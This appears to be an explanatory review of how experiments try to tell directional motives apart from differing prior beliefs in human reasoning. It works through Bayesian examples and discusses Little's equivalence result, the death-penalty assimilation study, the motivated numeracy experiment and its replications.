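# Experimental designs for separating directional motives from differing prior beliefs

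## Priors, evidence and directional motives

People who read the same evidence often still disagree, sometimes more than before. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have offered two broad explanations. One is that readers want to reach a particular answer and handle the evidence accordingly. The other is that readers have different prior beliefs, about the question itself or about whom to trust, and each draws a sensible conclusion given those beliefs. Researchers use a family of experimental designs to test which explanation holds in a given case, and how much each contributes when both do.

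The standard example is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), in which Stanford students read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure in detail. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 undergraduates and kept 48, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. They chose students whose answers were consistent on whether they favoured the penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought existing research was on their side. Each student read a card with one study's result, then a description of its method along with criticisms, and then did the same for the other study. The students rated how good and how convincing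 each study was, and how far their own views had shifted, on scales from −8 to 8.

| Mean answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the pro-deterrence study | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the anti-deterrence study | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Convincingness of the pro-deterrence study | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Convincingness of the anti-deterrence study | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported shift towards the death penalty, after both | 1.5 | −1.7 |

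Each side preferred the study that supported its view (biased assimilation) and reported that its view had become more extreme (attitude polarization).

The ratings result has replicated more consistently than the polarization result. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found both patterns again. But the students in the original study had estimated their own change of mind, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead compares attitudes measured before and after has found polarization. The original study also had no control group, since everyone read both sides. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of pro and con evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization does happen after mixed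 evidence, but infrequently. The 1979 data offer slight support for this. After reading only the result of the pro-deterrence study, supporters reported a shift of 1.3 towards the death penalty and opponents reported a shift of 0.4 in the same direction. The two sides moved in opposite directions on a single study only after they had read about methods and criticisms.

So the ratings are the firmer finding, and they have two explanations. Perhaps the students wanted their side to be right and looked for faults in anything that contradicted it. Or perhaps they thought a study that clashed with what they took to be well established was probably flawed, much as an engineer who reads about a perpetual motion machine suspects the instruments. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review that argues for the importance of motives, grants that this experiment allows either reading.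 The selection of students made the two explanations harder to separate. Lord and colleagues kept only people whose attitude, factual belief and view of the research all agreed, which nearly ensured that each participant wanted and expected the same result.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say what a reader without any wish in the matter would do, researchers usually turn to Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds. If someone gives a claim probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), so 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

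posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it deters crime, and an opponent thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Both read a study whose result is twice as probable if the death penalty deters crime as if it doesn't. The supporter's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89 percent, and the opponent's rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33 percent. If a second, equally strong study then points the other way, its likelihood ratio is 1/2, and both people return to their original probabilities.

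The supporter moved 9 percentage points on the first study and the opponent 13, although they gave it the same weight. Percentage-point changes are easy to misread in this way, so many analyses use log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Doubling the odds adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the log odds, which takes the supporter from 1.39 to 2.08 and the opponent from −1.39 to −0.69.

The arithmetic also shows that two readers with different priors on a claim will update in the same direction if they assign the evidence the same likelihood ratio. They update in opposite directions only if they interpret the evidence differently, which other background beliefs can cause them to do. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) suggest how this might have happened in the capital punishment case. Together, the two studies imply that murder fell in about half the states that adopted the death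 penalty and rose in the other half. Someone who thinks states adopt the penalty because murder is already rising would have expected increases in nearly all of them, and so takes a fall in half as evidence of deterrence. Someone who thinks adoption depends on local politics sees equal numbers of rises and falls and concludes that the penalty has no effect. Neither person in this example has a directional motive, but such a motive can also inflate or shrink the likelihood ratio, and the final beliefs may then look the same.

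### Wanting an answer and expecting it

Kunda defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of reasoning, and distinguishes two kinds. An accuracy motive is a wish to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is. A directional motive is a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda counts reasoning under either motive as motivated, but Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that researchers now mostly use "motivated reasoning" only when a directional motive dominates and distorts how someone processes evidence. The two motives can coexist, as when a parent badly wants to know whether a child is ill and also badly wants the answer to be no.

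Experimenters typically strengthen the accuracy motive by giving participants more reason to avoid a wrong judgment without making any one conclusion more attractive. For instance, they may tell participants that they will have to justify their answers. In the studies Kunda reviews, participants given this warning often think harder and rely less on first impressions, provided the warning comes before they see the information. But in one experiment, participants who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details.

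Directional motives also have limits. According to Kunda, people search memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and they adopt it only if they can assemble a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that their search was one-sided. This fits the early part of the capital punishment data, where students shifted their views toward an unwelcome result until they read objections to it in the materials.

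A directional motive concerns how much someone wants a claim to be true, and a prior concerns how likely they think it is. The two usually align in politics, but they can differ. For example, a patient waiting for a biopsy result may fear that a lump is malignant and also expect it to be, putting the chance at 70 percent. Her doctor then mentions a scan result that is half as likely if the lump is malignant as if it is benign. By Bayes' rule, her odds of malignancy should fall from 7:3 to 7:6, or 54 percent. If she engages in wishful thinking, she will lower her estimate too far, perhaps to 40 percent. If she overprotects her existing belief, she will lower it too little, to about 65 percent. The two explanations therefore predict opposite errors for her, although they made the same prediction for a committed supporter of the death penalty.

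Kunda's own 1987 experiment was an early attempt to use this kind of gap. People read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, and the difference among women vanished when the article described the disease as minor. This pattern seems to show a directional motive. But Benoît and Dubra noticed that participants also estimated their own chances of getting the disease, and the heavy consumers' estimates were about 30 percent higher than the light consumers' whether the article called the disease serious or harmless. The threatened women criticised the article more but, by this second measure, believed it just as much.

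Another approach is to ask people separately what they believe and what they want. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged a fictitious study of it. Belief and desire each contributed to the bias in their judgments. Hutmacher and colleagues add that separate questions may not fully isolate the two causes, since someone may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works.

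### Errors that have no preferred direction

People make several well-documented mistakes about probability regardless of what they want to be true, so a departure from Bayes' rule is not by itself a sign of a directional motive.

Conservatism means updating beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, in either direction. Starting from even odds, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should take someone to 80 percent, and equally strong evidence on the other side should take them to 20 percent. A conservative reader might stop at 65 and 35. An experiment that delivers only unwelcome news will make this person seem to resist it because it is unwelcome, even though equally strong welcome news would have changed their belief just as little.

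Base-rate neglect is roughly the reverse, because it gives the prior too little weight. Suppose a disease affects one person in a hundred and a positive test is nine times as probable in the sick as in the healthy. A positive test raises the odds of having the disease from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8 percent. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is will say 90 percent. People make this error even though hardly anyone wants to reach that conclusion.

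The third error, favouring what one already believes, is the hardest to distinguish from a motive. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their prior beliefs, search harder for refutations, and judge those arguments weaker. This can happen without any desire for a particular conclusion. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which shares two authors with the capital punishment study, traced biased assimilation to a failure to think of possibilities at odds with one's current view. Kunda lists it among the studies in which urging people to be accurate did not remove the bias, as one would expect if people already want to be accurate but lack the right procedure.

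Some favouring of this kind is also correct, which makes the error hard to identify. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, built a formal model of both Bayesian and biased learners, in which biased assimilation can appear even when the learner is unbiased. Suppose, for example, that readers give any study an even chance of being sound, and that a sound study reports the truth while an unsound one is equally likely to report either result. A pro-deterrence result is then three times as probable if the death penalty deters as if it doesn't (75 percent against 25), whatever the reader believed beforehand. After seeing such a result, an opponent who gave deterrence a 20 percent chance should raise that to 43 percent, but should also lower the chance that the study is sound from 50 percent to 29. A supporter who gave deterrence an 80 percent chance should raise the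 chance that the study is sound to 62 percent. Both are reasoning correctly, and their quality ratings differ in the way the students' did.

The opponent makes a mistake if they then use their lowered opinion of the study as a reason to discount its result, because this counts the prior twice. If both readers do this with one pro study and one con study, judging each from their starting beliefs, the supporter ends at 90 percent and the opponent at 10. Correct reasoning would have left them at 80 and 20. Mixed evidence has polarized the readers, even though the calculation includes nothing about what either of them wants.

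This error looks like a motive because most people in most studies would like their beliefs to be true. But it would protect a dreaded belief just as well, as with the patient who clings to the expectation of cancer. Definitions of a directional goal vary. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, include a desire to maintain one's existing belief, which may be unconscious, so under their definition the patient might be motivated too. A practical way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person would be glad to turn out wrong, as the patient plainly would.

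### What follows for persuasion

Knowing why people reject evidence helps in deciding how to persuade them. Druckman and McGrath compare two people who dismiss a scientific report on climate change. One is trying to get the answer right but distrusts scientists in general. The other dismisses the report because they dislike its conclusion. The first person can be persuaded by evidence they find credible, perhaps from a religious authority they trust, or by something that raises their trust in scientists. Changing the source may do little to persuade the second person, because they would find any source less credible once it supported the unwelcome conclusion.

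When a disagreement rests on a background belief, more evidence on the main question can widen it. Benoît and Dubra advise settling the background issue first. In their example, this means establishing why states adopt the death penalty before presenting the murder rates.

Researchers can counter a directional motive by weakening it or by making the conclusion less threatening. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues on a US energy law. People tended to support the law when their own party endorsed it and oppose it when the other party did. The endorsements made no difference among those whom the researchers had told to justify their position on the law. Some of the original gap may have been cheerleading, in which people give answers that favor their party without necessarily believing them. Hutmacher and colleagues illustrate the second option with a conservative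 who may warm to climate policy presented as protecting God's creation but reject the same policy presented as a lesson about the limits of capitalist growth.

The difference is one of degree. If Kunda is right that people accept unwelcome evidence when they can't refute it, strong evidence will also move many motivated readers. Mistaking ordinary distrust for a directional motive may be worse than the reverse, because a communicator who does so stops looking for evidence that the audience would have accepted.

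## Why a motive and a different prior can produce the same beliefs

To detect directional motives, researchers often ask participants what they believe, give them a signal (a piece of evidence), ask again, and compare the changes across groups such as Democrats and Republicans. The political scientist Andrew Little showed that this comparison can fail to distinguish a motive from a different prior. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, a 2021 preprint whose result he published in *Political Behavior* in 2025, he models people who want to be right and also want to reach a particular answer. He proves that each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no directional motive and a different prior who would hold exactly the same beliefs after any signal.

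### A motive that multiplies the odds

The proof is short. Call the probability that the evidence supports for each possible state of the world qᵢ, and the probability the person actually gives it pᵢ. Let vᵢ stand for how much the person likes believing in that state. As Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, sets out the problem, the person chooses the beliefs p that maximize

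Σ pᵢvᵢ − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum is the pleasure the beliefs give. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it acts as a penalty for ignoring the evidence. Setting the derivative to zero for each state, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, gives

pᵢ = qᵢe^vᵢ / Σ qⱼe^vⱼ

The person multiplies the probability of each state by a number that depends only on how desirable that state is, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. They don't have to do this consciously. For a claim that is either true or false, the motive multiplies the odds by a factor D, which is e raised to the difference between the two values of v.

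Now add evidence. The motivated person's odds after a signal are

prior odds × likelihood ratio × D

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so this is the same as (prior odds × D) × likelihood ratio. The part in brackets is another prior. A Bayesian who started with that prior and had no directional motive would reach the same beliefs.

Suppose the evidence so far puts a claim at even odds, and a person's motive multiplies the odds by 3. A source then gives either a favourable signal, with a likelihood ratio of 4, or an unfavourable one, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

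| Reader | Before the signal | After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive, prior odds 1:1 | 1:1 (50%) | 4:1 (80%) | 1:4 (20%) |
| Motive with factor 3, prior odds 1:1 | 3:1 (75%) | 12:1 (92%) | 3:4 (43%) |
| No motive, prior odds 3:1 | 3:1 (75%) | 12:1 (92%) | 3:4 (43%) |

Asking for the prior first doesn't solve the problem, because the motive already affects the prior that the reader reports. The motivated reader reports 75 percent, then moves to 92 or 43, exactly as Bayes' rule requires of someone who starts at 75. The even odds that the evidence supports never appear in the data. According to the preprint, collecting beliefs on several related questions, or over several rounds of evidence, doesn't help either.

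Little also notes that e^v has the same place in this formula as the likelihood has in Bayes' rule. So a wish works like a piece of evidence that the person never saw, in this case one with a likelihood ratio of 3. Enough real evidence will outweigh it. After five unfavourable signals, the supported odds are 1:1024 and the motivated reader's are 3:1024, or probabilities of about 0.1 and 0.3 percent. People with opposite wishes would therefore come to agree if the evidence kept arriving, and their agreement wouldn't show that they had no motive.

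### When the motive acts on every update

So far the motive has multiplied the odds only once, however much evidence came in. It could instead multiply them after every signal. The person then uses their inflated belief as the new prior, updates on the next signal, and inflates the result again. From the reported odds of 3:1, a favourable signal now leads to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36:1, or 97 percent, and an unfavourable one leads to 3 × 1/4 × 3 = 9:4, or 69 percent. These reports imply likelihood ratios of 12 for the favourable signal and 3/4 for the unfavourable one, instead of the actual 4 and 1/4.

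Anyone who knew that the true ratios were 4 and 1/4 would see that something was wrong with the reports. But nobody knows the true ratios for a newspaper article or a politician's speech, so an unusual opinion of the source can account for the same reports. Suppose a reader with no motive thinks the source gives favourable signals with probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false. Matching the reports requires a/b = 12 and (1−a)/(1−b) = 3/4, which gives a = 0.267 and b = 0.022, whereas the real source has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. This reader thinks the source is hostile to the claim and will usually give unfavourable signals even if it is true. The reader therefore treats a favourable signal as strong evidence and an unfavourable one as weak evidence, which is roughly how many partisans treat the other side's newspapers.

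Opinions about how often the source gives each signal can explain only some of the beliefs that a motive produces. If the factor is 5, the apparent likelihood ratios become 20 and 5/4. A person who starts at 5:1 (83 percent) rises to 99 percent on a favourable signal, but also rises, to 86 percent, on an unfavourable one. No opinion of this kind can produce both increases, because the probabilities of the two signals add up to one. If favourable signals are more probable when the claim is true, unfavourable signals must be less probable when it is true, so one of the signals has to lower the belief. In this example, such opinions can no longer explain the beliefs once the factor reaches 4, the likelihood ratio of the favourable signal. A modest motive will therefore pass unnoticed when the evidence is strong.

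### The average of future beliefs

This follows from a general rule that a Bayesian's expected posterior equals their prior. The probability of receiving a signal, times the probability of the claim given that signal, is the probability that both occur. Adding this up over all possible signals gives the probability of the claim. People who could foresee becoming more confident on average should therefore already be more confident. For example, someone who starts at 75 percent and knows that the source is right 80 percent of the time expects a favourable signal with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent. Their expected posterior is 0.65 × 92.3 + 0.35 × 42.9 = 75 percent.

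A Bayesian's expected posterior must equal their prior. The expectation uses the person's own probabilities for the signals, so it helps to ask participants to predict them. The reader who thinks the source is hostile and the reader whose motive acts at every update both start at 75 percent, then move to 97 percent after a favourable signal or 69 percent after an unfavourable one. The first reader should give a favourable signal only a 21 percent chance, which makes their expected posterior 75 percent. The second, if they know how the source works, will give it about a 65 percent chance. Their expected posterior is then 87 percent, 12 points higher than a Bayesian with the same prior could expect.

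Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, prove more generally that people's beliefs after each signal and their forecasts of those beliefs identify a single set of opinions about the source, if any set fits. One fits only when the forecasts average out to the prior and people foresee the range of beliefs they might end up with. These conditions could fail without a directional motive. In an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, which Bohren and Hauser mention, participants learned from their own past behaviour on a task. They interpreted what they saw correctly but underestimated how much they would learn from it.

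Without such forecasts, very little can be tested. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, gives an example in which everyone starts at 50 percent. Afterwards, a quarter of them are at 80 percent and the rest are certain the claim is true. Although nobody's belief fell, all of them could be Bayesians if each had thought there was a 44 percent chance of a third signal that would have disproved the claim, and that signal never came. The person with the factor of 5 could be Bayesian for the same reason. Suppose they believed that, if the claim were false, the source would have published an outright refutation 80 percent of the time. Any weaker report, even an unfavourable one, could then be evidence for the claim.

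Molavi proves more generally that, with a finite number of possible states and a prior that gives each of them some probability, any pattern of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule. To restrict the posteriors, a researcher has to make assumptions about what people believe about the source. If people know which signals are possible but may be wrong about how often each occurs, the prior must lie between the lowest and highest posteriors. If they also have the frequencies right, the average posterior across many people must equal the prior. An experimenter can make these assumptions reasonable by telling participants which signals they might get and how likely each one is, but a researcher working with survey data on real news usually can't.

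### Trust, and evidence that drives people apart

Background beliefs can matter in ways other than hostility to a source. Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) reports that graduate students in the sciences, and working scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, rated research more highly when its results agreed with what they already believed. Koehler argued, as Gerber and Green later did, that a Bayesian might do much the same.

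Matching people on their priors about the claim wouldn't remove the problem, because they could still differ in how much they trust the source. Suppose two readers both think a claim is 50 percent likely, and neither cares whether it is true. One gives a newspaper a 90 percent chance of being reliable, and the other gives it 10 percent. Both assume that a reliable paper reports the truth and an unreliable one is equally likely to call the claim true or false. If the paper reports that the claim is false, the first reader drops to 5 percent and the second to 45.

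Background beliefs can even send people in opposite directions, as with Benoît and Dubra's two readers of the death penalty studies. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, study such cases with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts influence one another, with a probability attached to each link. They work out which networks should make two people with opposing beliefs both more confident, which should make both less confident, and which should move them in the same direction. In earlier simulations, reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, they had found polarization "relatively common" among the Bayesian models they considered. Those simulations don't show how often people reason this way, but in an experiment in the 2014 paper, people tended to move in the directions the analysis predicted.

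For example, a town council might announce extra tests of the drinking water. Before the announcement, Anna thinks there's a 70 percent chance that the water is safe, and Ben thinks there's a 30 percent chance. Anna believes that a council that tests a lot looks after its water, so she puts the chance of such an announcement at 60 percent if the water is safe and 30 percent if it isn't. Ben believes the council tests only when it has found something, so he puts the chance at 10 percent if the water is safe and 40 percent if it isn't. After the announcement, Anna's estimate that the water is safe rises to 82 percent, and Ben's falls to 10 percent.

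Had the council announced nothing, Anna would have fallen to 57 percent and Ben would have risen to 39. Each expected their confidence to stay the same on average. Dorst stresses in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions rule out *predictable* polarization, whatever people's background beliefs or trust in sources. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, and so rejects those assumptions. If everyone in a study gets the same message, the experimenter can't tell whether people would have moved apart on any message. To find out, the experimenter has to vary the message's content. If Anna grew more confident whether or not the council announced tests, and she considered no third outcome possible, differing opinions of the council couldn't explain it.

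A person's trust in a source may itself be the product of a motive, so explaining a belief by trust doesn't rule out an effect of desirability. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019) considers someone who likes a politician and reads in a newspaper that she has abused her office. He has no particular feelings about the newspaper, but if he wants to keep thinking well of her and wants his beliefs to be consistent, he may have to conclude that the newspaper is biased.

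Suppose the reader initially sees a 50 percent chance that the politician is honest and, independently, a 50 percent chance that the paper is biased. A biased paper always attacks her, while a fair one does so only if she is corrupt. After the attack, three possibilities remain, each with a probability of one third: she is corrupt and the paper is fair, she is corrupt and the paper is biased, or she is honest and the paper is biased. The chance that the paper is biased has therefore risen to 67 percent. If the reader then triples the weight of the last possibility out of a wish that she be honest, the chance that she is honest rises from 33 to 60 percent, and the chance that the paper is biased rises to 80 percent.

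A researcher who measured this man's trust in the paper after he read the article would find low trust, and might think it explained why the article hadn't persuaded him. Measuring trust beforehand is better, but past wishes may have shaped his earlier trust too.

### A Bayesian explanation doesn't rule out a motive

Any belief produced by this kind of motive has a Bayesian equivalent, so finding a Bayesian explanation that fits the data is weak evidence that no motive was involved. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* makes this point, though sceptics of motivated reasoning seem to mention it less often than the converse, that beliefs that look motivated may come from different priors. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, defend Bayesian accounts but call much of the evidence "symmetrically undiagnostic". They suggest that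 researchers measure how confident people are in their priors, and the full shape of those priors, so that Bayes' rule makes sharper predictions. That would help to rule out some Bayesian explanations, but it would not rule out a motive that was already present in the prior.

The equivalence holds only if the motive attaches to states of the world and stays the same whichever signal arrives. Someone who enjoys certainty for its own sake might square the odds, turning 4:1 into 16:1 and 1:4 into 1:16. No change of prior can do this, because a different prior multiplies both odds by the same number. In *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, Bronnikov (2025) extends Little's formula to continuous quantities and accepts that preferences over whole probability distributions can break the equivalence, but finds such preferences less plausible. A citizen may want to believe that there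 will be peace, but it would be odd to take satisfaction in a probability of war of exactly 0.87. A love of certainty also favors no particular conclusion, so it isn't the kind of motive most political studies examine.

Other researchers doubt that a motive should act like a prior. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that people unconsciously work out how probable a hypothesis is and then decide whether to believe it, as in Pascal's wager. Each belief has one value if it is true and another if it is false. The person weights these values by their probabilities, adds them up, and adopts the belief with the higher total, called its expected value. In one of Rigoli's examples, climate change has a probability of only 20 percent given the evidence. Believing in it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If believing that climate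 change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will believe in climate change.

In this model, however, wanting a claim to be true doesn't affect the decision about what to believe, because if the claim is true, you benefit whether or not you believe it. The decision depends instead on how bad each mistake would be. The patient waiting for a biopsy result might therefore overestimate her chance of cancer, since wrongly dismissing the possibility would be far worse than worrying for nothing.

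Rigoli argues that the evidence favours this account. Reviews of research on probability judgments have found mixed support for wishful thinking, while the fewer studies that varied the consequences of mistakes found an effect more consistently. In one, Harris and colleagues (2009) had participants read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly. Participants rated the child as more likely to pick a poisonous apple when the father could put up a fence in response to their estimate than when he could do nothing. This result isn't conclusive, because a participant who knew that the father would act on the estimate might have given a high one as a warning, without believing it.

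Rigoli's model also has the identification problem, at least when researchers observe only which hypothesis people accept. Suppose believing the truth is worth 5 and believing a falsehood is worth 2, so that a person accepts whichever hypothesis is more probable. Now add a bonus of 1.5 for believing in climate change whether or not it is real, perhaps because the person has already taken that position in public. The person now accepts climate change whenever its odds exceed 1:3, a probability of 25 percent. Someone with no bonus whose prior odds were three times as high would make the same choice after every signal. The two might differ in how confident they felt, but to use that difference, a researcher would need to know how feelings of confidence translate into survey answers.

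The models differ when the message itself changes the motive. In another of Rigoli's examples, Tom is mildly sceptical about climate change and hates Jane. Hearing her warn about it makes agreeing more unpleasant for him, and he becomes more sceptical. Rigoli's claim that theories without motives can't explain this sort of backfire is too strong, given the example of Anna and Ben. Tappin and Gadsby also note that unbiased Bayesians can show backfire, though they find it to be rare. One set of experiments they review, by Wood and Porter, found no cases across 52 political topics and more than 10,000 people. Still, a motive that starts or grows during an experiment differs from a prior, and an experimenter can look for it.

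### What a design has to add

All of this leaves a researcher needing something that a wish and a prior would not affect in the same way.

Telling participants how accurate a signal is fixes the likelihood ratio, so an unusual opinion of the source can no longer explain why someone updates as if the ratios were 12 and 3/4 when the true ones are 4 and 1/4. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that this makes the task less realistic, because political news doesn't come with a stated accuracy. Participants also have to believe the accuracy they are told.

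A message can instead be uninformative, meaning it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so every Bayesian should keep their prior belief, whatever it is, but a motive that triples the odds at each update would still triple them.

Both approaches miss a motive that acts only once and is already in the reported prior. The person in the table with a factor of 3 responds correctly to signals of known accuracy and wouldn't change their belief after an empty message. The experimenter can detect this motive by setting the prior too, for instance by having a computer choose the true answer with a known probability. A report of 75 percent would then clearly differ from the 50 percent that the participant had been told.

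The other way to detect a motive is to assign it at random, giving some participants a reason to want one answer and others a reason to want the opposite. Randomization makes the two groups' priors alike on average, so any gap that opens between them must come from the assignment. If the motive multiplies one group's odds by 3 and divides the other's by 3, people who would have been at 50 percent end up at 75 and 25 percent before seeing any evidence. The design works only if the assignment is not itself evidence about the claim. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that most scholars now accept that a test has to manipulate motives experimentally, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly for partisanship.

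Finally, an experimenter can hold the facts constant and change their order, or change whether participants take them to be real or hypothetical. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order, so if beliefs differ by order, something people learned early may have given them a motive that affected how they read the rest. Memory and attention can also produce order effects, so the experimenter needs a comparison that accounts for both.

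## Judging studies that swap the conclusion or the source

Much of the experimental evidence for politically motivated reasoning comes from two designs. In outcome switching, researchers describe the same method to everyone, but tell some people it produced a result their side would like and others that it produced the opposite. In party cues, researchers attribute the same message or policy to one party for some people and to the other party for the rest. If people rate the method higher when the result suits them, or the policy higher when their own party backs it, researchers often conclude that a directional motive affected their reasoning.

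### What random assignment isolates

Random assignment ensures that a difference in answers comes from the version people read, but changing the version may affect more than what they want to believe. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that it also affects how well the material fits people's prior beliefs and how credible its source seems. The designs therefore violate excludability, the assumption that assignment affects answers only through the cause under study, here the motive.

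Switching a study's reported outcome can produce a large effect even among people with no directional motive. In the earlier example based on Gerber and Green, an unbiased opponent of the death penalty saw a 29 percent chance that a study finding deterrence was sound. If a researcher randomly told half of a group of such opponents that the same study found no deterrence, that half should put the chance at 62 percent. The change in the reported finding would cause the whole 33-point gap, but only by changing how surprising the result was.

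Party cues have a similar problem. Suppose a voter has found that 75 percent of Democratic bills do what she wants, and 30 percent of Republican ones. She reads a short summary of a new bill. The summary is twice as likely to describe a bill she would like as one she wouldn't, before taking the sponsor into account. If the bill is Democratic, her odds of liking it are 3:1 × 2 = 6:1, or 86 percent. If it is Republican, they are 3:7 × 2 = 6:7, or 46 percent. She might reasonably support the bill under one label and oppose it under the other, because the sponsor's party is evidence about the parts that the summary left out.

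Druckman and McGrath list three possible explanations for a party-cue effect. People may infer something about the policy from its sponsor, as this voter does. They may change their opinion to protect their identity as a party member. Or they may keep their opinion and change only their answer, to show support for the party. A fuller description of the policy would leave people less to infer from the party label, but it wouldn't show whether they had changed their opinion or only their answer.

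### The motivated numeracy experiment

The best-known use of outcome switching is probably the experiment that Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) report in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They recruited 1,111 US adults through the polling firm YouGov, placed them on a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican, and gave them a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to use quantitative information. Each participant then interpreted one table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study tested a skin cream:

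| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. In the first version, the correct answer was worse, because 75 percent of the users improved (223 of 298), compared with 84 percent of the others (107 of 128). Many people get this wrong because they notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works. A second version swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. Two more versions used the same numbers for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and asked whether the ban made crime more likely to fall or to rise.

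Overall, 59 percent of participants answered incorrectly. In the skin cream versions, more numerate people did better, and liberals and conservatives did equally well. In the gun versions, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points for those who got seven right. The 20-point difference between those estimates had a margin of error of 16 points, so the data are compatible with numeracy increasing the advantage a little or a lot.

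Numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited people's politics. When the table showed crime falling under the ban, highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than less numerate ones. When it showed crime rising, they were 11 points more likely, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Conservatives showed the opposite pattern.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by "identity-protective cognition". One citizen's opinion of gun control has almost no effect on policy, but a citizen who disagrees with their group can lose friends and standing. People therefore accept a first impression that favours their group's position and look harder at one that threatens it. Only the more numerate can find the correct answer by looking harder, so the more numerate members of opposing groups end up further apart than the less numerate.

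The same explanation works if the first impression is surprising instead of threatening. Suppose people expect their first reading of a table to be right 70 percent of the time, and this table seems at first to show that the ban increased crime. Someone who had thought an increase only 20 percent likely now has odds of 1:4 × 7:3 = 7:12, or 37 percent, and has good reason to check. Someone who had thought it 80 percent likely has odds of 4:1 × 7:3 = 28:3, or 90 percent, and has little reason to check. Checking helps only people who can work out the proportions, so this would produce a partisan gap that grows with numeracy, even if nobody wanted a particular answer to be correct.

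Kahan and colleagues found that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed a gun ban increasing crime than when it showed a decrease. They hadn't predicted this result, and suggest it arose because many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban to be ineffective. If expectations can produce a 26-point difference, they could also have produced some of the partisan gap. The skin cream versions can't rule this out, because liberals and conservatives presumably had different expectations about gun bans but not about an invented cream.

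### Replications

The claim that numeracy increases polarization has mostly failed to replicate, though the partisan gap itself has held up better. Persson and colleagues tested 3,000 participants in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures, and three mixed results, one of which is Persson's.

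The failed replications contradict the original result to different degrees. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics biased people's answers but did not find that numeracy made the bias worse. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and colleagues gave 1,114 participants similar tables about masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics, and reported no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

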